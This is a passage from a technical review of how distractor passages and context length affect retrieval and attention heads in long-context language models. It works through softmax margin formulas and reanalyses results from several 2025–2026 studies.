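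Retrieval heads and induction heads should differ most at the first word of an answer, because plain induction is least able to supply that word. An experimenter could score it separately from the later words. If removing induction heads causes errors only in the later words, then induction heads mainly continue a retrieval that other heads have begun.

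## How do distractors pull a head away from its target?

A distractor can disrupt retrieval without changing the needle, because any attention the distractor receives comes from other tokens. The softmax formula gives the amount of attention they lose.

### How much attention is left for the target

Suppose that one token holds the answer and *N* other tokens compete with it, each with an attention logit that is *m* lower. This gap *m* is the logit margin. If the target's logit is *s*, softmax gives it a weight of *e^s* divided by *e^s* + *N e^(s−m)*. Dividing top and bottom by *e^s* leaves

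$$\text{evidence attention} = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-m}}$$

The target's pre-softmax score should exceed that of neutral filler by a large margin and that of distractors by a smaller one. With a margin of 10, the target keeps 0.96 of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens and 0.41 among 32,000. With a margin of 2.5, it keeps only 0.11 among 100 distractor tokens. Each distractor token receives as much attention as about 1,800 filler tokens.

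Under this formula, attention to the evidence stays constant only if *N e^(−m)* does, so the margin *m* must rise by about 2.3 each time the number of competitors *N* grows tenfold.

### The first distractors do most of the damage

Gao and colleagues tested this by keeping the length of the text fixed and replacing more and more of the filler with distractors. They used questions from four datasets and 200 examples for every combination of length and distractor share. These are some of the results at 128,000 tokens, with repeated sentences about grass and sky as the filler:

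| Model and dataset | Accuracy with no distractors (%) | 1% distractors | 10% | 100% | Part of the total loss within the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 96.0 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 81.0 | 63.0 | 41.0 | 32.0 | 82% |

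If every distractor did the same harm, the last column would show 10 percent. Across all four datasets, the figure for these two models ranges from 58 percent to the whole loss. (Gao and colleagues give 58 percent as their example and attribute it to Qwen on Natural Questions, but in their accuracy tables it belongs to Llama.)

The name for this pattern, "the first drop of ink", makes the number of distractors sound smaller than it is. Each passage has 100 to 150 tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens holds roughly a thousand passages. At 10 percent, about a hundred of them are distractors, and at 1 percent, about ten. Ten distractors lowered Qwen's score on TriviaQA by 18 points but lowered Llama's score on Natural Questions by only 1.5 points.

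### Why the curve is steep and then flat

The softmax formula explains the shape. Let *p* be the share of competing tokens that belong to distractors, *R* the number of competing tokens for each token of the target passage, and *m* with a subscript the margin for filler or for distractors. Then

$$\text{evidence attention} = \frac{1}{1 + R\left[(1-p)\,e^{-m_{\text{filler}}} + p\,e^{-m_{\text{distractor}}}\right]}$$

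As *p* rises, the denominator grows linearly, so the target's attention follows a convex curve, falling steeply at first and then flattening. Adding 1 to a denominator of 1.2 nearly halves the target's attention, but adding 1 to a denominator of 40 barely changes it.

Gao and colleagues prove convexity with a slightly different formula, which has two flaws. It leaves out the number of tokens in the target passage, in effect treating the passage as a single token, which overstates the competition. It also represents each passage by its mean logit. Softmax adds up exponentials, so the mean understates the effect of a few high logits. A passage of two tokens with logits of 0 and 6 has a mean of 3, but it gets about ten times the weight of two tokens with logits of 3. This error affects both the target and its competitors, so it could make the target's share look either too large or too small.

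The convex shape survives both corrections, provided that adding distractors doesn't change the average exponential for either kind of text. The absolute values don't survive. The table below applies both formulas to a target of 125 tokens in a text of 128,000, with margins of 8.5 for filler and 2.5 for distractors:

| Distractors | Evidence attention, target counted as 125 tokens | Evidence attention, target counted as one token |
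|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.037 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.0009 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Counting the target's tokens also changes what the theory predicts for short texts. At 4,000 tokens, with the same margins, the corrected formula predicts that 29 percent of the fall in attention occurs within the first 10 percent of distractors, while the original formula predicts 95 percent. In the accuracy tables, the share of the accuracy loss that occurs there ranges from about zero to 53 percent across the two models and four datasets, which fits the corrected formula much better. The match is only rough, because the total losses at that length were 20 points or less and accuracy needn't fall in proportion to attention.

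### Margins measured inside a model

Gao and colleagues measured attention logits in Llama-3.1-8B to test whether distractors have smaller margins than filler. They chose heads by a version of the query-focused score, using 50 examples for each setting, and measured the margins on another 150. The margin was about 7 to 10 for the repeated filler sentences and 2 to 3 for distractors, with an average difference of 5.83. They calculated that a distractor token receives about 340 times as much weight as a filler token, and that when distractors make up 10 percent of the text, they receive 97 percent of the weight that goes to competitors.

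The difference shrank from 8.0 when distractors made up 1 percent of the text to 4.1 when they made up 90 percent. Gao and colleagues argue that this strengthens the effect, because the first distractors have the greatest advantage over the filler they replace.

At 128,000 tokens the attention weights were too small for the computer's number format, so the study ranked heads by their logits instead. But adding the same amount to all of a head's logits leaves its weights unchanged, so a head whose logits are high everywhere could rank near the top without preferring the right passage. Although the ranking was very stable between samples, this doesn't rule out such heads.

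The filler was also unusually easy to ignore. On TriviaQA at 128,000 tokens, with no deliberate distractors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.0 percent when the filler was sentences about grass but only 42.5 percent when it was random Wikipedia passages. Ordinary prose evidently competes with the target too, so margins measured with filler about grass and sky probably understate the difficulty of a real document.

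### Sharpening the attention

If small margins cause the problem, enlarging them might solve it. Dividing every attention logit by a temperature below 1 enlarges all the margins. With 100 distractor tokens and a temperature of 0.9, a margin of 2.5 becomes 2.78, and the target's share of attention rises from 0.11 to 0.14.

Gao and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with Natural Questions, and accuracy fell at every proportion of distractors. They attribute this to the model having learned to work with a temperature of 1, so that changing it after training disrupts computations that depend on the usual attention weights.

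The result doesn't refute the softmax account, because the change apparently applied to all attention heads, including those that need to spread their attention widely. Lowering the temperature also helps only when the target has the highest logit. If a distractor's logit is higher, it moves attention from the target to the distractor. Changing the temperature in retrieval heads alone would be a better test.

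### The strongest of many rivals

The calculations so far give every distractor the same margin. Real logits vary, and a head may fail because one passage in ten thousand happens to match the question very well. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They assume that the distractors' logits are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and that the target's logit can't exceed some limit.

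The target keeps a given share of attention only if no distractor's logit passes a certain threshold. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the distractors' mean, one distractor stays below it with a probability of 99.87 percent. All of 100 distractors stay below it with a probability of 87 percent, and all of 1,000 with a probability of 26 percent. With 10,000, at least one is practically certain to pass it. The highest of *N* draws is typically about *σ*√(2 ln *N*) above the mean, so the target needs a margin over the average distractor of at least roughly

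$$m \geq \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The required margin grows slowly with the number of distractors. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 3.0 for 100 distractors, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million. But no fixed margin is enough for every length, so as texts get longer, a model must either separate the target more clearly or reduce the number of strong distractors.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it considers only the strongest distractor, and the others also take attention. For large *N*, the distractors' combined weight is about *N e^(σ²/2)* times that of a token with the mean logit, so the target's logit must exceed the mean by about ln *N* + *σ*²/2 to keep half of the attention. This margin is never smaller than the extreme-value requirement. With 10,000 distractors and a standard deviation of 2, it is 11.2, while the extreme-value requirement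 is 8.6. Under these assumptions, many moderate distractors can together take most of a head's attention even if none has a higher logit than the target.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested the assumptions on the attention scores of two open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, in texts with 20, 50 and 100 distractor sentences. The scores weren't normally distributed, and at 100 sentences they weren't independent. Even so, the average maximum in Llama was within 7 percent of √(2 ln *N*) at all three sizes. In Gemma it was close at 20 and 100 sentences but far too high at 50 (4.18 instead of 2.80). This is weak evidence about retrieval heads because they pooled every head in each model, and most of those heads presumably do no retrieval.

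Another experiment varied the number of distractors directly, with 15 trials at each setting. Gemma-3-4B had to find a secret code in a text with 50 other sentences, some of which were identical to the one containing the code except for the number.

| Identically worded sentences with another code | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy from guessing among the codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 67 | 50 |
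| 2 | 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 40 | 25 |
| 5 | 7 | 17 |
| 10 | 13 | 9 |
| 20 | 7 | 5 |
| 50 | 0 | 2 |

Guessing among the codes would also produce this curve, in which the first distractors again appear to cause most of the harm. Nothing in the text marks one code as the right one, so the distractors conflict with the needle and the model has no rule for choosing between them. A head that attended equally to every code would be doing as well as it could.

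Distractors that a careful reader could rule out did much less harm. When the other sentences gave a "backup code" instead, Gemma made no errors with up to 100 of them. In a separate test, Ghaffari and colleagues gave larger models 300 records with the same wording, each about a different fictional character. GPT-4.1 answered 96.7 percent of the questions correctly and cited the right record every time, so it made its few errors after finding the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.9 percent, based on only 36 successful calls. The total number of distractors therefore matters less than how many of them the model can't easily tell from the target.

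### Heads that follow irrelevant text

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether attending to the wrong text causes wrong answers. They looked for heads that do harm when a prompt contains irrelevant text and intervened on them.

The basic test puts a sentence such as "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". The added sentence doesn't mention a capital, so it counts as neutral filler, yet it lowers the score the model gives "Berlin". On average, a short unrelated sentence lowered the correct answer's score by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of five models and raised it by 0.5 in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B. A drop of 1.5 cuts the answer's odds against an alternative with an unchanged score to less than a quarter of their previous value. The effect levelled off once the irrelevant text reached about 50 tokens.

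Kukreja and colleagues score each head by multiplying two quantities and averaging over many prompts:

$$\text{intrusion score} = \text{attention to the irrelevant text} \times \text{fall in the head's support for the answer}$$

Both quantities refer to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. A head's support is how much its output directly raises the answer's score. An increase in support counts as zero. Intrusion heads are the heads with the highest scores.

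For most of their analysis, Kukreja and colleagues used 20 of these heads per model, after excluding the 40 strongest retrieval heads. The irrelevant sentence about computers drew between 9 and 25 percentage points of these heads' attention. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, almost all of that attention shifted from the token that marks the beginning of the text. This token is the attention sink, which these heads normally attend to when the model answers from memory.

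What the heads read in the irrelevant text made words like "computers" more likely but did little to make "Berlin" less likely. In Qwen, the heads' combined support for the distracting words rose by 2.32, of which 2.19 came from the irrelevant text. Their support for the right answer fell by 0.25. None of that fall came directly from the irrelevant text. Instead, the heads passed on less support from other tokens, mainly the last token of the question.

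Lost attention can explain only part of this. In Llama, the question's words lost very little attention weight, so their content must also have changed, perhaps because other heads had already mixed in information from the irrelevant sentence.

### Blocking the irrelevant text

Kukreja and colleagues then blocked attention from the last position to the context in about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1 percent of the total. They chose the heads once, on questions like the one about Germany, and tested the block on four other tasks. On average, it recovered 57 percent of the accuracy lost to the added text. Blocking the top 20 intrusion heads without excluding retrieval heads recovered only about 30 percent, presumably because some of those heads also read useful text.

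One of the tasks comes close to an ablation crossed with the number of distractors. Kukreja and colleagues kept the two supporting passages for each HotpotQA question and added up to eight paragraphs that didn't support the answer. These are the scores before and after blocking:

| Model | No added paragraphs (%) | 4 added, intact → blocked | 6 added, intact → blocked | 8 added, intact → blocked |
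|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 → 44 | 22 → 56 | 18 → 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 40 → 42 | 30 → 59 | 24 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 50 → 46 | 26 → 48 | 22 → 52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 32 → 36 | 22 → 40 | 18 → 38 |

Blocking the heads changed accuracy by 4 points or less with four added paragraphs, but raised it by 20 to 34 points with eight. The effect of blocking clearly depended on the number of distractors. A ceiling effect can't fully explain this, because four paragraphs had already lowered Llama's accuracy by 24 points and blocking recovered none of that loss.

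However, in all four models, blocked accuracy was higher with six added paragraphs than with four, although more distractors should make the task harder. The intact scores are all even percentages, while several blocked scores are odd, which suggests that the two conditions used different numbers of questions. The table also has no random-head control, so blocking ten other heads might have helped too, by reducing how much the model reads from a cluttered context.

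The results on simple facts fit poorly with these large gains. Blocking ten heads in Llama raised the correct answer's score by only about 0.01, after a short irrelevant sentence had lowered it by 1.45. Longer answers might explain some of the difference, since the block applies to every word the model writes. Without matched controls, the HotpotQA test is better evidence that blocking can help than that these particular heads cause most of the damage.

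The evidence that intrusion heads differ from retrieval heads is more consistent. The lists of the top 20 heads of each kind shared only 3 to 6 heads. When the context stated the answer, blocking the heads found only on the retrieval list lowered the answer's score in Llama by 0.49, while blocking those found only on the intrusion list lowered it by 0.06. The gap was smaller in Qwen (0.37 and 0.23), and in Pythia blocking the intrusion-only heads lowered the score more.

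There may be several kinds of distracting head. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes earlier work on contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to repeat words from the prompt, even random or irrelevant ones. Removing certain heads reduces this tendency. Kukreja and colleagues compared their top 20 intrusion heads in Llama with 36 published entrainment heads and found no overlap.

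### Retrieval changes as the list gets longer

Adding similar items can also change how a model retrieves. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied this with lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one of the people. They distinguish three ways of finding the answer:

- A positional mechanism works out that the question is about, say, the fourth pair and retrieves the drink or food from that place.
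- A lexical mechanism looks for the item paired with the name in the question.
- A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model has prepared earlier.

To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second list, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and asked about Ann. They copied the model's internal state at the last token of that run into a run on the original list with a question about Tim. The model should answer "jam" if the copied state means "second pair", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points to pie. If the copied state had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

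With 20 pairs, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it explained only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour in the middle. There its signal spread over neighbouring pairs, and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar pattern in all nine models they tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The positional mechanism became less reliable as the number of pairs grew, which explains why earlier work on two or three pairs had found it sufficient.

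The experiments changed the model's whole internal state at one position and didn't ablate individual heads, so the results don't show which heads carry each signal. But if different heads support the lexical and positional mechanisms, ablating a head could do more or less damage with a longer list because the model had switched mechanisms.

### Removing retrieval heads while adding distractors

Few studies vary the number of distractors while removing retrieval heads. More often, researchers vary the number of heads, as in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*.

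Some related experiments vary the number of distractors. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) describes a system that searches a long text in stages, ruling out whole regions before a head attends to individual tokens. The paper follows only one retrieval head in a Qwen model, on two RULER prompts of 64,000 tokens. The search opened few branches when the prompt had a single needle, and many more, in several parts of the text, when it had many similar needles.

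*TaskPress* (2026) varied the number of needles in RULER's multi-key task while discarding part of the model's stored keys and values. Retrieval remained robust with a moderate number of needles but not when needles filled the text. Discarding keys and values affects what every head can attend to, so the result doesn't show whether retrieval heads became more important.

Distractors compete with the needle for a head's softmax attention. If they lower the head's attention to the evidence from 0.96 to 0.11, the head carries much less information from the needle to the answer, so removing it should have a smaller effect. Accuracy can still suggest the opposite. Suppose a head adds 4 times its evidence attention to the answer margin (the log-odds of a correct answer), and the rest of the model adds 3 when there are no distractors and nothing when there are many. Removing the head lowers the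 margin by 3.84 without distractors and by only 0.44 with many, yet accuracy falls by about 5 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second.

| Measure | No distractors, intact | No distractors, head removed | Many distractors, intact | Many distractors, head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer margin | 6.84 | 3.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy (%) | 99.9 | 95.3 | 60.8 | 50.0 |

Removing the head lowers the score by 5 points without distractors and by 11 with them, even though distractors reduce the head's contribution to about a ninth of its original size. The prediction changes if the head can distinguish the target from the distractors. Its attention to the evidence would then stay high while the rest of the model became less reliable, so the head would account for a larger share of the model's performance. If the head mostly attends to a distractor, it may be promoting the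 wrong answer, so removing it could raise the score.

An experiment could separate these cases by keeping the text at 8,000 tokens and replacing filler with 1, 4, 16 and 64 distractors, each of which the question clearly rules out. At each distractor count, the experimenter would remove retrieval heads and matched random heads, and measure both how much the heads attend to the evidence and the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the highest-scoring distractor answer. If removing the retrieval heads narrows that gap more as distractors are added, the heads are helping the model choose between the passages. If removing them narrows it less, the distractors have already drawn the heads away from the evidence.

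## Is the difficulty the length or the competing content?

A longer text usually contains more passages that resemble the target. If a retrieval head fails at 100,000 tokens, the cause could be the length itself or the additional similar passages. Ghaffari and colleagues distinguish a text's raw length from its effective distractor count, the number of distractors whose scores could plausibly come close to the target's. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed. Researchers have tried this in three ways and reached different conclusions.

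### Hiding the filler

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that length by itself harms performance. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU, HumanEval (a set of programming problems) and a simple task of adding three out of 50 listed variables.

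The filler was Paul Graham's essays, whitespace or hidden text. Du and colleagues hid the text by blocking all attention to it while still counting its positions. The model could then read only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the two were 30,000 positions apart. In a further test, the researchers put the whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence stayed next to the question.

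These are the percentage points that Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of filler:

| Task | Accuracy without filler (%) | Essays | Whitespace | Whitespace before the evidence | Hidden filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | about 96 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | about 87 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | about 63 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | about 57 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

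Hidden filler can't take attention from the evidence, so softmax competition doesn't explain the losses in the last column. Mistral-7B also lost between 8 and 34 points with hidden filler. Distance explains only some of the damage. Moving the evidence next to the question more than halved the loss from whitespace on the variable-addition task but made almost no difference on MMLU. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the losses don't rise smoothly with length. With hidden filler, Llama lost 70 points on variable addition at 26,250 tokens and 50 at 30,000.

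The "perfect retrieval" in the title refers to a separate test, in which the model had to recite the evidence and question word for word. With essays as filler, Llama recited 97 percent of the MMLU problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, the same as without filler, but its accuracy in answering the problems fell from 63 to 39 percent. Retrieval was less accurate in other cases, such as Mistral's on MMLU, where exact recitations fell by 29 points.

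Reciting is also easier than finding the right detail while solving a problem. The recitation prompt ended with the same heading that appeared above the evidence, so an induction head could have found the heading and copied whatever followed. To add three variables, the model has to pick them out from 47 others in the same format, and these distractors stay visible when the filler is hidden. A model could recite the whole list and still retrieve the wrong values when it does the sum.

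Whitespace did less harm to two of the three commercial models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables correctly every time at 30,000 tokens, and lost 1.0 and 3.9 points on MMLU. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent on MMLU. That is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required format.

### Leaving the same filler visible

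If hidden filler shows the cost of length, the same filler should cost at least as much when the model can see it. Yinuo Liu tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. The needle is a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth, and the prompt ends with "The secret code of the river is". Liu compared four versions of each text:

- The short version contains only the needle and the question.
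- The neutral version adds random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- The hidden version contains the same neutral filler, but the model can't attend to it.
- The competing version adds sentences with the same wording as the needle, each with a noun drawn at random from a list of 51.

The last three versions have the same length and the same needle position. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, where the fall in log-probability is the median and the neutral filler for that column is random numbers:

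| Filler | Accuracy (%) | Fall in log-probability of the right code | Probability left, compared with the short text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 96 to 99 | 0.004 | 99.6 |
| Neutral, hidden | 48 to 54 | 1.20 | 30 |
| Competing | 11 to 21 (range from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 4.76 | 0.9 |

Accuracy fell by 46 points when the random numbers were hidden but didn't fall when they were left visible. The needle is equally far from the question in both cases, so distance can't explain the difference. Liu attributes the drop to the gap of thousands of empty positions in the hidden version, which never occurs in training. The tokens in between might also help carry information forward from the needle, as they can when heads can attend only to nearby text, but Liu didn't test this.

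The results of Du and colleagues give this objection some support. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy fell more with hidden filler than with visible essays, which could hardly happen if hiding text only removed a distraction. On the variable task, however, the essays lowered accuracy more than the hidden filler did.

Hiding filler lowers the log-probability by different amounts in different models, and by only 0.1 to 0.4 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Visible neutral filler can also hurt performance. OLMo-2-1B got 91 percent right with 2,048 tokens of it, although the other four models were nearly perfect up to 4,000 tokens.

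### Conflicts that grow with the text

The competing version makes the effect of length harder to isolate because longer texts also contain more conflicts. The nouns are random, so some sentences give the river a different code. Texts average 0.8 of these conflicts at 512 tokens, 3.2 at 2,048 and 50.5 at 32,768, and every text of 4,096 tokens or more has at least one.

As in Gemma's secret-code test, the best a model can do is to guess evenly among the codes. With *k* conflicts, this lowers the log-probability of the right one by

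$$\ln(k + 1)$$

With 50.5 conflicts, the unavoidable loss is about 3.9, and Liu measured 4.76. At 8,000 tokens, there should be about 13 conflicts and an unavoidable loss of about 2.6, and Liu measured 2.82. A model that found every code but had no way to choose between them could therefore show most of the measured loss. This explanation can't be exact, because guessing evenly among the codes would be right only 2 to 7 percent of the time over this range, and Liu reports higher accuracy.

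Sentences that resembled the needle but named another noun did little harm. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without a conflict, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent, and the number of these distractors explained at most 0.3 percent of the variation in loss. With at least one conflict, accuracy was 25 to 52 percent. Liu couldn't measure the effect of these distractors separately in longer texts, because every version with competing content also contained conflicts.

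Distractors may matter more when they share the target's format. When Ghaffari and colleagues compared several kinds of distractor at a fixed length, records in the same format as the target lowered accuracy most.

### Evidence attention as a predictor

Liu also measured attention to the needle. In each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the needle in the short version, and averaged their attention weights from the last token of the prompt to the needle. This evidence attention was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short texts and between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing filler.

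Liu then compared two predictors of the fall in log-probability in 126,473 trials with texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Log(1/evidence attention) explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2 to 8 percent. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the figures were 32 and 2 percent.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until evidence attention fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply. A head's attention to the needle can evidently fall a good deal before the answer gets worse, which can also produce a ceiling effect.

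This evidence is correlational and comes from one synthetic task in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Conflicts could produce the correlation without any contribution from the eight heads. If a head attends equally to the needle and *k* conflicting sentences, the needle's share of its attention falls to 1/(*k* + 1). If the rest of the model also gives the codes in those sentences equal probability, the probability of the right code falls by the same factor. Attention and probability would then move together even if the heads' output had no effect on the answer. In texts without conflicts, evidence attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variance, though there was little loss to explain.

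The comparison with length is also somewhat uneven, because the main analysis varies length by a factor of four while the content ranges from harmless numbers to direct contradictions. A design with mild distractors and a wider range of lengths would probably give length a larger share.

An experimenter could test the heads' role directly by blocking them from attending to the conflicting sentences. If this made the right code more likely, and doing the same to random heads did not, the heads' divided attention would be a cause of the failure.

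### Shortening the text

Gao and colleagues instead removed passages from texts of 131,000 tokens until 27,000 tokens remained. Their Filter Hard procedure starts with 80 percent distractors and 20 percent random Wikipedia passages, and removes only distractors. Filter Random starts with the proportions reversed and removes only random passages.

Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount under both procedures until the text was down to 47,000 tokens. Filter Hard did better only below that length, as the distractors almost disappeared. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the recovery comes from shortening the context, and that removing distractors helps mainly when almost none remain.

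Converting their percentages into amounts of text gives a somewhat different picture:

| Total length | Distractor tokens, Filter Hard | Distractor tokens, Filter Random |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | about 105,000 | about 26,000 |
| 47,000 | about 21,000 | about 26,000 |
| 27,000 | about 1,000 | about 26,000 |

At 47,000 tokens, the two texts contain similar amounts of distracting material, so the competition account would predict their similar accuracy. The evidence for an effect of length is that Filter Random helped even though it left every distractor in place. But random Wikipedia passages also compete with the target, so removing them both shortens the text and reduces the competition.

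In a second experiment, called proportional reduction, Gao and colleagues shortened the text from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of distractors at 20, 50 or 80 percent. Accuracy rose along nearly the same curve in all three cases. Shortening the text also reduced the number of distractor tokens, from about 65,000 to 13,500 at the 50 percent share, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length, although they describe it as doing so. With a distractor margin of 2.5 and a target of 125 tokens, the softmax formula predicts that attention to the evidence rises from 0.02 to 0.10, even if length has no separate effect.

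Their accuracy tables contain a cleaner comparison. At one extreme, all the added text consists of the sentences about grass and sky, so length grows with very little competition. At the other, it consists entirely of distractors. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Model | Neutral, 4,000 tokens (%) | Neutral, 128,000 (%) | Distractors, 4,000 (%) | Distractors, 128,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
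| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.4 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1 | 86.3 | 82.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.6 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 78.4 |

Lengthening the context with neutral text lowered accuracy by 19 points in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and not at all in the largest (80 billion). Adding distractors lowered accuracy in every model, by 11 to 47 points. Competing content therefore accounts for most of the loss in the three larger models, and for all of it in the largest. In the smallest model, length also does substantial harm, even with hardly any competing content.

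Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, found a similar difference between stronger and weaker models on BABILong, using texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Arjmandi kept every sentence about the people and objects, including the irrelevant ones, and removed only text taken from old novels. Cutting prompts to a quarter of their length raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.6 to 27.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 32.5 to 42.9. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained less than 2 points. GPT-5.5 already scored 93.3 percent, but Opus scored 72.5, so it had plenty of room to improve.

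Arjmandi also shows a problem with shortening prompts by cutting out the middle, as many studies do. GPT-5.5's score fell from 92 to 31 percent because the facts it needed survived in fewer than 1 percent of the shortened prompts. An experimenter who looked only at the scores might conclude that the model benefits from longer contexts.

### Why the conclusions differ

The tasks differ in how much the model has to do after it finds the evidence. In Liu's task, it only has to copy a code. Math and programming problems also require several steps of reasoning, and length might disrupt those steps without affecting the copying. Liu found signs of this on MMLU, where 30,000 hidden tokens lowered the scores of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B by between 11 and 18 points. This roughly reproduces the earlier result.

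On the same exam, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with 4,096 visible neutral tokens and 53.9 percent when those tokens were hidden. With 4,096 whitespace tokens, it scored 36.0 percent. Long whitespace is evidently not neutral, at least for this model, so the whitespace tests are weaker evidence about length. The essays are closer to ordinary long text, and with them Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell by more than 20 points at 7,500 tokens. Liu didn't test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so how much neutral length harms reasoning remains uncertain.

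Du and colleagues showed that shortening the prompt can restore much of the lost performance. They had Mistral-7B recite the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only what it had recited. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. But the new prompt is shorter and also omits the essays, so we can't tell from this improvement whether the length or the essays had lowered accuracy.

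Studies also differ in what they use as competing content. Liu's strongest competitors contradict the needle, while Gao and colleagues used passages on the same subject that don't contain the answer. A model can in principle reject Gao's passages, so a failure there is better evidence about its ability to select the right text.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, isolated this milder competition by exchanging passages without changing their number. They gave two small models 20 excerpts of about 50 words, one of which contained the answer. The other 19 were the closest matches from a keyword search. In the control, they replaced 15 of those with excerpts from much further down the search results. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly:

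| Model | Answer excerpt alone | 19 close matches added | 15 of them replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

The exchange recovered only 15 to 21 percent of the loss, and Qwen's gain could be due to chance, though both models improved more clearly on measures that credit partial answers. With 80-word excerpts, Qwen's exact matches didn't improve. The rest of the loss isn't necessarily due to length, because four close matches remained in the control, and a few distractors can cause much of the loss.

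### The control that head ablations need

If an experiment removes heads from a model and tests it only on a short neutral text and a long text full of distractors, it can't show whether the length or the distractors made the heads more important. The experiment also needs a third text with visible neutral filler and the same length and needle position as the text with distractors. Hidden filler won't work because hiding it may itself cause a failure.

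In an invented example, the needle is always 300 tokens before the question, so length can grow without adding distance. The experimenter removes 30 retrieval heads, and separately 30 random ones, and measures how far the answer margin falls:

| Heads removed | Short, neutral | Long, neutral | Long, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval heads | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Random heads | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
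| Difference | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The damage specific to retrieval heads grows by 1.7 from the first text to the last. The neutral text in the middle column shows that context length accounts for 0.1 of this increase and the distractors for 1.6. Without that column, the experimenter might attribute the whole increase to length.

The experimenter should first check that the neutral filler doesn't lower the intact model's accuracy, ideally testing two or three kinds, since both whitespace and random Wikipedia passages can lower it considerably. If the experiment includes conflicts, the experimenter should keep their number the same at every length and include a rule for resolving them in the prompt.

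A similar control is useful when the experimenter hides text from selected heads instead of removing the heads. If preventing a head from attending to the needle lowers accuracy, the cause may be the missing needle or the unfamiliar gap in the context. Hiding an equally long stretch of neutral filler near the needle would help distinguish the two.

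## Do attention sinks matter mainly in long contexts?

There are at least three ways to remove an attention sink, and they test different things. An experimenter can discard the first tokens from the model's memory, remove the heads that mostly attend to them, or train a model that never forms a sink. A model may depend heavily on the first tokens and still work without many of the heads that attend to them. The best-known experiment uses only one of these methods, and it breaks the model only once the text has grown long, which makes sinks look like a long-context phenomenon.

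### Discarding the first tokens

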